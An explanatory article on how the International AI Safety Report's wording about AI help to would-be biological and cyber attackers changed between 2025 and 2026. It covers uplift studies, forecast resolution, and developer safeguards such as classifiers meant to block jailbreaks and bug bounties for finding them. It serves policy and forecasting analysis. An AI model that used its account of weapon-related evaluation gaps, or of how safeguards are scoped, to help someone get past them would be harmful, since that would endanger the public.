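# What the International AI Safety Report said about AI help to biological and cyber attackers, 2025 to 2026, and how to resolve forecasts on it

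## What is the International AI Safety Report, and why would a forecasting question depend on it?

The International AI Safety Report reviews the scientific evidence on general-purpose AI, meaning AI models and systems that can do many kinds of task. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a Turing Award winner. Experts nominated by about 30 governments advise him, but the independent writing team decides what goes in. The writers read what companies, universities and public bodies have published, without running experiments themselves, and describe what they think it supports about what AI can do, what risks follow, and how people might manage them. Below, "the Report" means the whole series, and individual publications are identified by date.

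The series began at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, where twenty-nine countries and the European Union agreed to support a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI, the most capable models of the day. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), a one-page statement dated 2 November, sets out the terms. As host, the UK commissioned Bengio and promised a secretariat. (A longer UK government paper on the summit names the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology as the ministry responsible.) Bengio's team was to summarise the best existing research, produce no new material, make no policy recommendations, and publish before the next summit.

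Under those terms, a finding has to exist elsewhere before it can appear in the Report. The Report also tends to come out just before a summit, which gives a forecasting question a natural closing date. The first edition came out before the Paris summit of February 2025, and the second before the summit in India in February 2026.

The report's scope narrowed slightly in its second edition. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), was written with 96 experts and sorted risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, with sections on topics from fake content to copyright. The second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) covers only "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. Both editions cover cyberattacks and biological weapons under the same section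 numbers, 2.1.3 and 2.1.4, which makes the editions easier to compare.

### The publications and their dates

| Date | Publication | Subject | Biology and cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 January 2025 | First edition | Capabilities, risks and technical risk management | A full section on each |
| 15 October 2025 | First Key Update | New capabilities and what they imply for selected risks | A short passage on each |
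| 25 November 2025 | Second Key Update | Technical safeguards and risk management | Mainly as reasons for safeguards |
| 3 February 2026 | Second edition | Capabilities, emerging risks and risk management | A full section on each |

An edition is a full Report. A Key Update is a shorter publication released between editions because yearly publication proved too slow. In the First Key Update of the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) observed that AI can change significantly within months, sometimes weeks. Bengio called that update a bridge to the next edition in a press release carried by AAP as *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*. That update, published in October, covers capabilities and risks. The *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) refers back to it for those topics and covers how developers and governments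 were responding.

Three other dates and documents can trip up a question writer.

- The Interim Report. Bengio (2024), in *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, published a trial version in May 2024. It is neither an edition nor a Key Update. The confusion is easy to fall into because the January 2025 edition carries almost the same long title as its subtitle, and because the phrase "since the publication of the Interim Report" recurs throughout that edition. Change in the January 2025 text therefore usually means change since May 2024. In the February 2026 text it means change since January 2025.
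- The United Nations panel. The UN has its own Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs with Maria Ressa. It released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). A question that asks about "the international scientific report on AI chaired by Bengio" could point to either body.
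- The date on the web page. The press release in AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) puts the second edition on 3 February. Bengio's own website lists it, as Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, under 6 February. Three days hardly matter to a policymaker, but a question that closes on the 5th could turn on them.

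### Uplift, with numbers

Most arguments about AI and weapons depend on uplift, meaning how much better people do a harmful task with AI than with a stated baseline, usually the internet alone.

Suppose researchers recruit 200 people with little biology training and give them a proxy task, a harmless laboratory procedure that resembles a dangerous one. Half may use only the internet, while the other half may also use an AI model. Ten of the 100 people without the model succeed, compared with 15 of the 100 who have it.

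$$\text{uplift} = p_{\text{AI}} - p_{\text{internet}} = 15\% - 10\% = 5 \text{ percentage points}$$

The same result is a ratio of 1.5, so a headline could accurately report either that AI raises success by half or that it helps five people in a hundred. The baseline matters just as much. If only one person in a hundred could manage the task with no help at all, the AI group's advantage over that baseline would be 14 points, but a search engine would have supplied most of it. The relevant risk here is what the January 2025 edition calls "marginal risk", the risk a new tool adds to what existing technology already allows.

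The difference could also be due to chance. With twenty people in each group, the gap between 10% and 15% is one person. With a hundred in each group, the 95% confidence interval on that 5-point difference runs from roughly −4 to +14 points, so researchers could not distinguish a real effect from luck. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true 5-point difference at the usual 5% significance level, they would need close to 700 people in each group, all doing supervised laboratory work.

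Findings about uplift also depend on who is being helped. The January 2025 edition says a novice is typically someone with a bachelor's degree or less in the relevant field, and an expert someone with a PhD or more. It also notes that usage varies. Some evaluators count any member of the public as a novice, while others mean people with a biology degree. "Expert" can mean a new PhD or someone with decades in a specialism, and some studies define neither word. A model might help biology graduates a good deal but do nothing for someone who has never worked in a lab, and both results would be reported as findings about uplift for novices.

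### Why ask a panel?

For biological weapons, there may be no direct measurement of AI's effect to ask about, though a question writer would prefer one to the Report. In the January 2025 edition, Bengio writes that those who hold the key evidence about malicious actors and their technical bottlenecks keep it confidential to prevent misuse, that much of the relevant research is classified, and that the danger of the weapons often rules out testing. The position had not changed much a year later, when Bengio and colleagues called comprehensive studies of AI's effect on actual weapons development "rare, expensive, and constrained by legal and ethical considerations" and added that evaluators sometimes withhold their results entirely.

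For cyber, by contrast, researchers can legally test AI models' hacking skills and often do, but the results are an unreliable guide to real attacks. In the January 2025 edition, Bengio explains that scores can be too high because a model may have seen the test code or its published solutions during training. They can also be too low because the scoring ignores near misses that a human attacker could easily complete. Much of the evidence about how attackers actually use AI comes from AI companies' analyses of how their own products are misused.

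A forecasting question could instead rely on a published source, and the Report looks attractive compared with the others. A particular uplift study might never appear. A company's risk rating of its own model is public and dated, but the company sets the threshold and can move it. An intelligence agency may know more than anyone but publish only a paragraph. The Report is free to read, comes out on a roughly predictable schedule, and covers both subjects in every full edition, and its writers have no model to sell.

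The Report is still an imperfect substitute for direct evidence of how much AI helps attackers. The writers synthesise research, so they inherit most of its gaps. A result that a laboratory withholds from the public will not normally appear in the Report either. The panel adds judgement about incomplete evidence. A forecasting question about the Report depends on its wording, so even a forecaster who is certain about what AI can do may lose money. AI might give novices a great deal of help while the writers, lacking proof, decline to say so. They might also say so based on studies that later fail to replicate.

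### Resolution

A forecasting question is a claim to which people assign probabilities before the answer is known. Resolution is the decision that the answer is Yes, No or void. Void is for cases the question's writer did not foresee, such as a report that never appears. The resolution source is the document or body whose statement determines the answer. The resolver reads that source and decides the result, and is often a staff member at a forecasting site or the person who wrote the question.

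A resolver who relies on the Report has to interpret its wording, because it contains no number that would settle a question about the risks at issue here. The resolver must decide whether a sentence with "could" or "suggests" in it amounts to the claim in the question, and two careful people may disagree. The wording of the question and the choice of source therefore matter more than they do for a question such as whether a central bank will set its rate above 4%, where the resolver only has to check the number in the bank's announcement.

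A forecasting question that names only "the International AI Safety Report" as its source is ambiguous. The table above lists four publications, each with its own cut-off date for evidence, and each publication contains several texts.

### The layers of an edition

Someone who opens the January 2025 or February 2026 edition and reads from the front meets these layers in order:

- **Forewords.** Bengio signs one. Ministers sign the others: Clara Chappaz of France and Peter Kyle of the UK in 2025, Kanishka Narayan of the UK and Ashwini Vaishnaw of India in 2026. Politicians therefore wrote some of the sentences in the document.
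- **Short lists of findings.** The 2025 edition has "Key findings of the report", and the 2026 edition has "Key developments since the 2025 Report". The 2025 edition also has a Chair's note, a signed addition in which Bengio discusses advances made after the writers had finished.
- **Executive summary.** A few pages for readers who will go no further, with roughly a paragraph on each risk.
- **Key information box.** Each section opens with a handful of bullet points, many of them led by a sentence in bold.
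- **Section text.** The argument itself, with the studies, the numbers and the reservations. In 2026 most risk sections also have fixed sub-headings for updates, evidence gaps, mitigations and challenges for policymakers.

The January 2025 edition discusses AI and biological attacks in five places: the Chair's note, the key findings, the executive summary, the key information box and the section text. A statement on the subject could appear in any of them. They differ in length, and the shorter versions have less room for qualifications.

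Key Updates have fewer parts: a foreword by Bengio alone, a page of highlights, an introduction, then key information boxes and section text. In the reference lists, an asterisk beside a reference number marks work that an AI company published, or a preprint with at least half its authors at for-profit AI companies. The asterisks let a resolver quickly see how much of a paragraph relies on the developers' own claims.

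### Three test questions

Three sample questions serve as test cases for what follows. Each is worded as a forecasting site might word it, and each deliberately names the Report without saying which publication or which layer counts, because real questions often leave that out.

**The biology question:** Will the Report state that general-purpose AI gives novices meaningful help towards making a biological weapon, beyond what the internet gives?

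This question is about uplift for novices, compared with what they could do using the internet alone. A sentence about help to PhD biologists or about AI's extensive knowledge of virology would not meet it. "Towards making" means that help with one step could be enough, even without a finished weapon. "Meaningful" has no numerical threshold, so a reader could defend calling the 5 points in the worked example above either meaningful or negligible.

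**The cyber effect question:** Will the Report state that AI is increasing the speed, scale or effectiveness of real cyberattacks?

This is easier to satisfy than it looks, because the "or" means any one of the three would be enough. "Real" excludes competitions and laboratory tests. "Is increasing" requires an effect in the present, so a forecast that AI will make attacks faster would not count. A report that attackers use AI arguably would not count either, since they could use it without becoming any better at attacking.

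**The autonomous attack question:** Will the Report state that an AI system has carried out a real end-to-end attack?

An end-to-end attack is one that an AI system carries through every stage without human guidance. The January 2025 edition describes a typical sequence: the attacker surveys the target for weaknesses, gets in (perhaps with a phishing email), obtains higher privileges, moves through the network, and finally steals data or installs ransomware. An AI that handled all but one of those stages would not count. A single confirmed case would be enough to resolve this question, so unlike the cyber effect question, it needs no trend or comparison with a baseline. But confirming a case requires knowing what the humans did during the attack, and the attackers are best placed to know that.

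## How did the wording on biological weapons change?

Between January 2025 and February 2026, the International AI Safety Report described AI as having more and more knowledge of biology, and it gave less reassurance about the obstacles an attacker would still face. Help to novices decides the biology question. The Report's most prominent sentence on such help was about AI in January 2025, but by February 2026 it was about what AI developers had been unable to rule out.

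In the table, "box" marks a quotation from the key information box, and "text" marks one from the section below it. All the October quotations come from the text.

| Claim | January 2025 | October 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What AI can do | "can now provide detailed, step-by-step plans" (text) | "can provide more detailed, tailored, or accessible information" | "can provide detailed information relevant to developing biological and chemical weapons" (box) |
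| Whether it helps novices | "practical utility for novices remains uncertain" (box); "amplifies weapons risks by helping novices" (text) | "could soon assist users to develop biological weapons" | developers "unable to exclude the possibility that they could meaningfully assist novices" (box) |
| What still stands in the way | "substantial expertise and resources remain necessary barriers" (box) | some specialised knowledge and skills "may become more diffused" | barriers "still pose significant challenges for novices", some experts argue (text) |
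| How sure the writers are | real-world impact "remains unclear" (box) | "the evidence base remains limited and contested" | "evidence of real-world uplift is mixed" (text) |

### What AI can do

In January, Bengio wrote that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could produce better weapons plans than people with a relevant PhD. The February phrase "detailed information" seems weaker, since information is less than a plan. But the next bullet in the February box is broader than anything in the January one. Bengio and colleagues wrote there that AI systems match or exceed experts on many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) of knowledge relevant to biological weapons. The January claim rested mainly on OpenAI's tests of one model, o1.

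The wording on tacit knowledge, the know-how that people normally pick up by working in a laboratory, also changed. In January 2025, the International AI Safety Report discussed machines taking over such skills only in connection with laboratory robots, and added that nobody had tested this systematically for weapons work. A year later, it said that general-purpose AI could itself supply some kinds of tacit knowledge. It cited a study in which OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology protocols, a result that had also appeared in the October Key Update.

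The wording on specialised design software changed in the same direction. In January 2025, Bengio wrote that people still needed technical knowledge to use such tools well through a chatbot. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that chat interfaces let inexpert users operate the tools, though they found little research on how much easier this makes the work or how it affects overall risk.

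The capability claim became stronger, mostly because more tests supported it. But these tests measure knowledge, and someone can do well on written troubleshooting questions and still ruin an experiment. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that "substantial uncertainty remains" about what such scores mean for risk in practice.

### Whether it helps novices

The January edition contains two sentences about novices that are hard to reconcile. According to the key information box, the new models' "practical utility for novices remains uncertain". A few pages later, Bengio wrote that the evidence suggests AI "amplifies weapons risks by helping novices" to create or access existing weapons. That sentence comes at the end of a paragraph about the history of dual-use science (research that can serve both peaceful and military ends), and the box does not mention its claim.

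They can be partly reconciled. Bengio reported tests in which language models helped novices gather information and develop plans faster than they could with the internet alone. Bengio also warned that a novice with a good plan might still be unable to carry it out, and noted that nobody had published an evaluation of novices doing laboratory work under AI instruction. On this reading, AI helps novices plan, but whether it helps them in the laboratory is unknown. However, "helping novices to create" weapons is a stronger claim than helping them plan, and only the word "suggests" qualifies it.

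The claim became weaker in October, when Bengio wrote that AI systems "could soon assist users" to develop biological weapons. This wording puts the help in the future and refers to users of any kind instead of novices. The change is odd for experts, because the January edition had already reported OpenAI's conclusion that o1 could give them meaningful help with planning. It doesn't reflect a belief that the models had got worse, since the next sentences of the October Key Update describe what current models can do, and one adds that such advice could assist both experts and novices. A summary line in the same Key Update goes further and says AI is already "uplifting" biological threats. The most likely explanation for the weaker wording is that the Key Update applied a stricter standard of proof. It said that many of the studies lacked peer review or independent replication, and reported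 a significant debate about whether current systems would substantially assist realistic attackers.

The February box makes no direct claim about novices. It mentions them in a bullet reporting that major developers had released some models with extra safeguards after they could not rule out that the models might give novices meaningful help. The claims about AI itself are in the section text, where Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI systems let novices find and understand relevant information faster than internet searches alone would. They also wrote that AI can lower "existing expertise barriers", and cited some experts who think it makes weapons development somewhat easier than the internet does.

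The direct claim about novices hardly changed between January 2025, when it was about faster planning, and February 2026, when it was about faster information. The new evidence included a study in which AI gave substantial help on proxy tasks, but Bengio and colleagues called the evidence of real-world uplift mixed because earlier studies had found little or no effect. They also said it was unresolved whether AI mainly makes existing experts more efficient or brings in people with little prior knowledge.

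### What still stands in an attacker's way

In January the writers themselves said that there were barriers. Bengio wrote that expertise and resources "remain necessary barriers", and the executive summary has a similar line about real-world attempts.

By October the text described ways around these obstacles. Bengio wrote that cloud laboratories, which run automated experiments for remote customers, can cut some experiments from months to hours. Together with the spread of AI tools, he wrote, this might make the knowledge and skills that attackers had lacked more widely available. Humans were still essential for overseeing and carrying out the work.

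In February, Bengio and colleagues instead attributed the reassurance to "some experts", who argue that acquiring equipment, obtaining regulated materials and carrying out complex procedures remain significant challenges for novices. They added in the executive summary that it is difficult to assess how far material barriers still constrain anyone seeking these weapons. The February box mentions only "material barriers", while the January box also listed expertise.

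This is arguably the largest change in the biology section, but it is easy to miss because the February edition never states it directly. Little direct evidence supports the change. The February edition describes no case of a novice getting past the barriers. It presents better evidence than the previous year's edition that AI can supply expertise, but on materials and equipment it only expresses less certainty.

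### How sure the writers are

"Unclear", "limited and contested" and "mixed" describe different problems with the evidence, and the biology passages attach no probabilities to them, so they don't form a scale of confidence. In January, the problem was mainly missing evidence, which Bengio blamed on secrecy, bans on testing and a shortage of good evaluations. "Contested" in October suggests that people who had seen the same studies disagreed. "Mixed" in February means that studies existed but their results differed. Bengio and colleagues explained that this was partly because the older studies used small samples and had quickly become outdated as models improved.

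"Mixed" implies that at least one study found an effect, so a forecaster could reasonably read it as the most worrying of the three, though it doesn't indicate which way the evidence leans overall.

### How o1 went from "low" to "medium"

The January edition's best-known fact about biological risk is that OpenAI raised its assessment of its best model from "low" to "medium", which is a narrower change than it sounds.

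OpenAI then scored its models in four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) gives GPT-4o, an earlier model, a low score for CBRN and a borderline medium for persuasion. The highest category score set the overall score, so GPT-4o was already "medium" overall because of persuasion. A resolver who compared only the two models' overall scores could miss the change.

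According to Bengio, expert judges preferred o1's plans to those of people with a PhD 72% of the time, and its laboratory instructions 80% of the time, up from 55% for GPT-4. The model also supplied details that the expert evaluators could not find online, but it often left out crucial safety information. OpenAI concluded that o1 could meaningfully help experts with the operational planning needed to reproduce known biological threats, and rated the risk medium.

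Bengio pointed out that OpenAI did not test whether o1 was useful to novices, so the higher score was evidence about experts and planning. The score did not delay the release, because under OpenAI's rules only a "high" score blocked a model's release, and only until safeguards lowered the score to medium.

In June 2025, BGR reported OpenAI's view that o3 was still below the company's "High" threshold for biology, which a model reaches when it can give meaningful assistance to "novice actors with basic relevant training". The February edition's phrase "meaningfully assist novices" closely follows that definition. The Report's headline sentence on biology therefore took its focus on novices, and much of its vocabulary, from the rule OpenAI uses to decide when to add safeguards.

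### The safeguards behind the phrase

Three developers added safeguards for biological risk in 2025, and their reasons differed.

Anthropic was the first, releasing Claude Opus 4 in May under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections than it had applied to any earlier model. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) sets the threshold at a model that can "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" to obtain, produce or deploy CBRN weapons. Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 had crossed this threshold. It wrote that it "could not rule out the need for the ASL-3 Standard", which, read strictly, is about whether a set of rules applied.

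That was enough under Anthropic's policy, which, as *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains, requires the stricter standard both when a model reaches the threshold and when the company has not yet determined that the model is sufficiently far below it. Opus 4 had clearly outperformed its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some proxy tasks, and a few outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried before. Anthropic also had practical reasons that had little to do with Opus 4 in particular. It wanted to have the protections ready before it needed them and to start improving them through use. It kept the option of loosening them if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

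The main protection is a set of classifiers, separate language models that read requests and answers in real time and block a narrow range of harmful material. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples of forbidden, borderline and acceptable requests, and designed them to stop universal jailbreaks, which are prompting tricks that reliably get past a model's defences. The experts Anthropic consulted thought AI would mostly help with long processes that need repeated interaction, so the classifiers are not meant to stop people looking up single, commonly available facts. The company also paid outsiders to find jailbreaks, gave vetted users exemptions for legitimate work, and limited how fast data could leave its systems to make the model harder to steal.

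OpenAI followed in July with ChatGPT Agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks for its user. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the safety document for the launch, treats the system as High capability in biology but concedes that the company lacked "definitive evidence" that the system could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm. OpenAI's *GPT-5* repeats this reasoning almost word for word for the model gpt-5-thinking. Boaz Barak of OpenAI, quoted in the LessWrong post *GPT Agent Is Standing By*, said ChatGPT Agent was the first model that OpenAI had classed as High for biological risk. Its safeguards included training to refuse dangerous requests and classifiers that ran at all times. Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025) adds that OpenAI had systems to flag potentially unsafe requests for expert review.

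Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think set off an "early warning" alert for chemical and biological risk under the company's own framework, and the company added mitigations. In October, Bengio reported that the company had judged the model's technical knowledge sufficient for an early warning. That is a positive result on a test of knowledge, but an early warning, as the name implies, falls short of the threshold itself.

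October's Key Update gives each company its own sentence and keeps these differences. A month later, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) dropped them in *International AI Safety Report 2025: Second Key Update*, writing that three leading developers had strengthened their safeguards because their testing "could not rule out the possibility" that someone could misuse the models to help create biological weapons. That sentence applies Anthropic's wording to all three companies and doesn't mention novices. The February edition mentions novices again. Its box still uses one wording for all three companies, but a panel in the section text describes each case separately. For a forecast that depends on what a particular company found, the panel is a better source than the box, and the company's own document is better still.

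### Why "could not rule out" is not a finding of uplift

The 100-a-group trial from the previous section, with its confidence interval of about −4 to +14 points, shows the difference. Suppose that a company has promised to add safeguards if uplift might be as high as 10 points. (That number is invented. Real thresholds are in words such as "significantly" and "meaningfully".) Call the ends of the interval $L$ and $U$ and the threshold $T$. There are two things to check:

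$$\text{uplift found if } L > 0 \qquad\qquad \text{threshold ruled out if } U < T$$

The small trial's interval runs from −4 to +14. The upper end is above the threshold of 10, so the company cannot rule out the threshold and adds safeguards. The lower end is below zero, so the trial has not shown any uplift. With 700 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would narrow to roughly +1.5 to +8.5, which would show uplift and rule out the threshold. The company would therefore add safeguards after the small trial but not after the larger one, even though only the larger one shows that the model helps.

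Companies judge from a mixture of benchmarks, proxy tasks and expert opinion, so there is usually no single interval to look up, but the same logic applies. "Could not rule out" means that the evidence failed to show the model was safe enough, which is compatible with large uplift, small uplift or none. When Opus 4 came out, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky." He added that it was close enough that the company could not exclude the risk.

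The phrase does carry some information, because developers sometimes manage to rule the threshold out. Anthropic judged Sonnet 3.7 to be sufficiently far below its threshold, and found that Sonnet 4, a sibling of Opus 4, did not approach it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes an attempt to bring out the most dangerous biological abilities of a model whose weights the company planned to publish. OpenAI concluded that even then the larger model fell short of High, partly because it did not do well enough on complex protocol debugging. When a developer cannot rule the threshold out, this suggests that the model has come near it. How near one can infer depends on how good the tests were, since a poor test can rule out very little.

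Similar wording also appeared earlier in the Report. In the January 2025 box, Bengio wrote that rapid progress on benchmarks was making it "increasingly hard to rule out large-scale risks in near-future models". Four months later, Anthropic had that difficulty with Opus 4. Anthropic quoted the January edition's line about "lowering some barriers" when it explained why it had a threshold for these weapons, and the Report then cited Anthropic's decision in October and February. Anthropic also had its own test results, but part of the apparent agreement between the Report and the developers comes from each drawing on the other, so a forecaster should not count their statements as independent confirmations.

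Some readers have already treated the precaution as a finding. Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) says "raises" in its headline but "might raise" in its first sentence. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a security organisation that works on biological threats, more carefully took the High rating to mean that OpenAI saw a risk of meaningful help to novices and was being cautious. Looking back on Opus 4, Anthropic itself wrote that it could no longer confidently rule out the model's ability to uplift people with basic STEM backgrounds. This is easier to follow than its original line about the need for a standard, but it sounds more like a claim about what the model can do.

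### Did the conclusion rise, fall or change subject?

On the day the second edition came out, *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), by a writer at the University of Virginia, compared the new biology section with the previous year's. It described a "fundamental shift" in which the concerns of 2025 had turned into concrete developments. That description is defensible for capabilities, and the three companies' safeguards are concrete. It goes too far for help to novices, because a company can guard against a possibility without showing that it has come true. The piece is more accurate when it describes the industry's response as a move from theoretical concern to "operational precaution".

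A better argument that the conclusion became stronger comes from the February section's list of what had changed. There, Bengio and colleagues wrote that controlled studies and new benchmarks suggest AI can give "substantially more weapons development assistance than the internet alone". This claim is stronger than anything in the October passage, although they immediately added that larger studies were needed to confirm it. The claim also uses the right baseline for the biology question, the internet alone, but it does not mention novices.

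The argument that the report's conclusion weakened rests on a sentence in the January edition about AI "helping novices" to create or access weapons. The February edition has nothing as blunt. But the January sentence was an outlier, since the box in the same edition contradicted it or came close to doing so. Its disappearance may only mean that the February edition is more consistent.

The subject of the headline changed, while the underlying claim stayed roughly as strong. This makes the biology question hard to resolve, because no single statement contains all the wording it needs. The February box uses "meaningfully" and "novices", but in a statement about what developers could not exclude. The closest thing to a plain statement about AI is still the one from January 2025, in which Bengio reported that language models helped novices to develop plans faster than the internet alone did.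 The Report does not say whether faster planning is "meaningful help towards making a biological weapon", so the resolver would have to decide.

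## What had been measured about help to novices, and does the wording match it?

Researchers have compared novices with and without AI at answering technical questions, writing attack plans and doing laboratory work. AI helped a great deal with the questions. The planning studies had conflicting results, and in the only large laboratory trial, about as many people finished without AI as with it. The three most informative studies came out after the second edition of the International AI Safety Report in February 2026, so they also test how well the report's wording still fits the evidence.

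### Why researchers use proxy tasks

In the February edition, Bengio and colleagues explained that researchers who study AI's help with weapons, or publish the results, might inadvertently break national security law, the Biological Weapons Convention or the Chemical Weapons Convention. The results might also be an "information hazard", meaning knowledge that could do harm if it spread. Secrecy also makes data hard to get, especially on how states use AI. Researchers therefore test how much AI helps with proxy tasks, such as synthesising a medicine or growing low-risk bacteria.

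Good proxy tasks are hard to find. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, drew up criteria after running a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. They put safety first, so even a likely mistake must not produce anything hazardous. The task should also resemble something an attacker would have to do, and be hard enough that very few people manage it with the internet alone. In practice, AI's effect has been hard to measure both when most of the comparison group succeeded, which left little room for improvement, and when almost nobody in either group did, which left too few successes to compare.

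### Answering questions

The February edition's 94% figure for o3 against virology specialists comes from the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of written questions. Each question lists several statements, and an answer is correct only if it selects all the true ones and none of the false ones. With four statements, someone guessing at random would be right about 6% of the time.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that virologists scored 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while the best model scored 43.8%. That model beat nearly all the experts but still got more than half the questions wrong. The leading models have since reached about 52%, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026).

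These are scores for a model working alone, so they don't measure uplift. The judges' 72% preference for o1's plans over those of people with PhDs doesn't measure it either, because no novices took part. A novice using o1 might do as well as o1 by copying out its plan, or might do worse by asking the wrong questions or missing a mistake.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested AI help to novices directly, though only on tasks done at a computer. The 57 novices worked on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some had only the internet, while others could also use a range of AI models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4. The main result was that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet (95% confidence interval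 2.63 to 6.87).

That figure is an odds ratio, which sounds bigger than the change in accuracy it describes:

$$\text{odds ratio} = \frac{p_{\text{AI}}/(1-p_{\text{AI}})}{p_{\text{internet}}/(1-p_{\text{internet}})}$$

Accuracy rose by a factor of about 3.5, from about 5% to just over 17%, which is a very large effect. On the virology test, novices scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with AI, which was higher than the experts' score.

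The study has some weaknesses. Only ten people without scientific backgrounds took the written tests, and they alternated between working with and without AI rather than doing so in a random order. Some participants had experience evaluating language models, which is unusual for novices. A few found questions from two of the tests posted in full online. But a rise from 5% to 28% would take a lot of cheating or luck, so the effect is probably real.

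In the study by Zhang and colleagues, AI made no significant difference on one long virology task. They suspect this is because they had given every participant the key research paper. If so, part of AI's advantage on other tasks came from finding the right document. Novices with AI often did worse than the models did alone. On a molecular biology test they scored 25.3%, against 49.2% for the best model. A model's benchmark score is therefore a poor guide to what a novice will achieve with it.

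### Writing a plan

The first controlled studies of planning found little benefit from language models. The RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, had 15 teams plan a biological attack, some with the internet only and some also with a language model from the summer of 2023. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) report in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* that the viability of the two groups' plans did not differ significantly (p = 0.64). If the models made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that big nearly two times in three.

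OpenAI ran a similar study with GPT-4. It recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. Within each group, it randomly assigned people to use the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy, too small to be conclusive.

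In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues contrasted these two studies with a newer one, Anthropic's May 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4. They wrote that AI without the relevant safeguards had given "substantial assistance", compared with the internet alone, on proxy tasks for acquiring a biological weapon. Anthropic reported an effect of 2.53 times in its safety document for the model.

Zhang and colleagues mention Anthropic's trials and then describe earlier uplift studies as extremely small, giving eight to ten participants as an example. If the Opus 4 trial was that small, it was a tenth of the size of OpenAI's. Yet Bengio and colleagues criticised the two older studies for small samples but not the Opus 4 trial, although they later added that larger studies were needed. They also called the trial a "real-world uplift study". They define this as only a study in which people attempt a task with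 and without a model, but a reader could easily take it to mean laboratory work.

A much larger planning study followed in July 2026. Gupta and colleagues, from Amazon and Nemesys Insights, recruited 527 novices, 139 of them for biology. The biology group had taken at least one relevant college course but had not completed a biology degree. Some participants planned with the internet on the first day and revised their plans with a pre-release model on the second. Others used only the internet, and a third group had the model from the start. Experts graded the plans without knowing which participants had used AI.

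Material uplift appeared only in radiological weapons, not in biology. Experts still rated the model's help as expert-level in 19% of the AI-assisted biology plans, another sign that good output from a model does not automatically lead to good work by its user.

"No material uplift" is a narrower finding than "no uplift". Uplift counted as material only if AI improved a score by a statistically significant amount and by at least 10% of the scale, both when novices started from scratch and when they revised an existing plan. Nobody tried to carry out the plans, so the grades are experts' guesses about what would have worked.

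The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small trial that settles much less. Novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a historical virus, using either Beam or Kimi K3, a Chinese model. The result was not statistically significant, and Beam's developers concluded that neither model offers novices material uplift. The trial doesn't support that conclusion because it had no internet-only group. Without one, two models that both helped a lot would look the same as two that didn't help at all.

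### Working in a laboratory

Someone with an excellent plan may still contaminate the samples, misread a machine or fail to notice that the cells are dying. Only a laboratory test can show how often these mistakes happen.

The Los Alamos pilot was an early attempt at such a test. Ten employees with no laboratory experience spent about three days trying to get bacteria to produce proinsulin, a harmless precursor of insulin. Five had o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet. Three of the five with o1 finished on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it.

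That is a ratio of 3, but with groups of five, chance alone would favour the AI group by at least that much about one time in four. Staff also helped anyone who got stuck. After a second attempt, four of the five with o1 had finished. Romero-Severson and colleagues report that three of the five in the other group had finished, although their own account of the attempts adds up to two. They concluded that the task had been too easy to separate the groups well.

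The researchers' observations are more useful than the score. In early trials, a version of ChatGPT that could take video and audio often told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. This problem seemed to go away with o1, but o1's long answers slowed people down.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported the results of the large trial on 18 February 2026, fifteen days after the second edition came out. This is almost certainly the study Bengio and colleagues meant when they wrote that the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry consortium, had partly funded research on novices, with results still to come. The Forum helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, but had no authority over the design.

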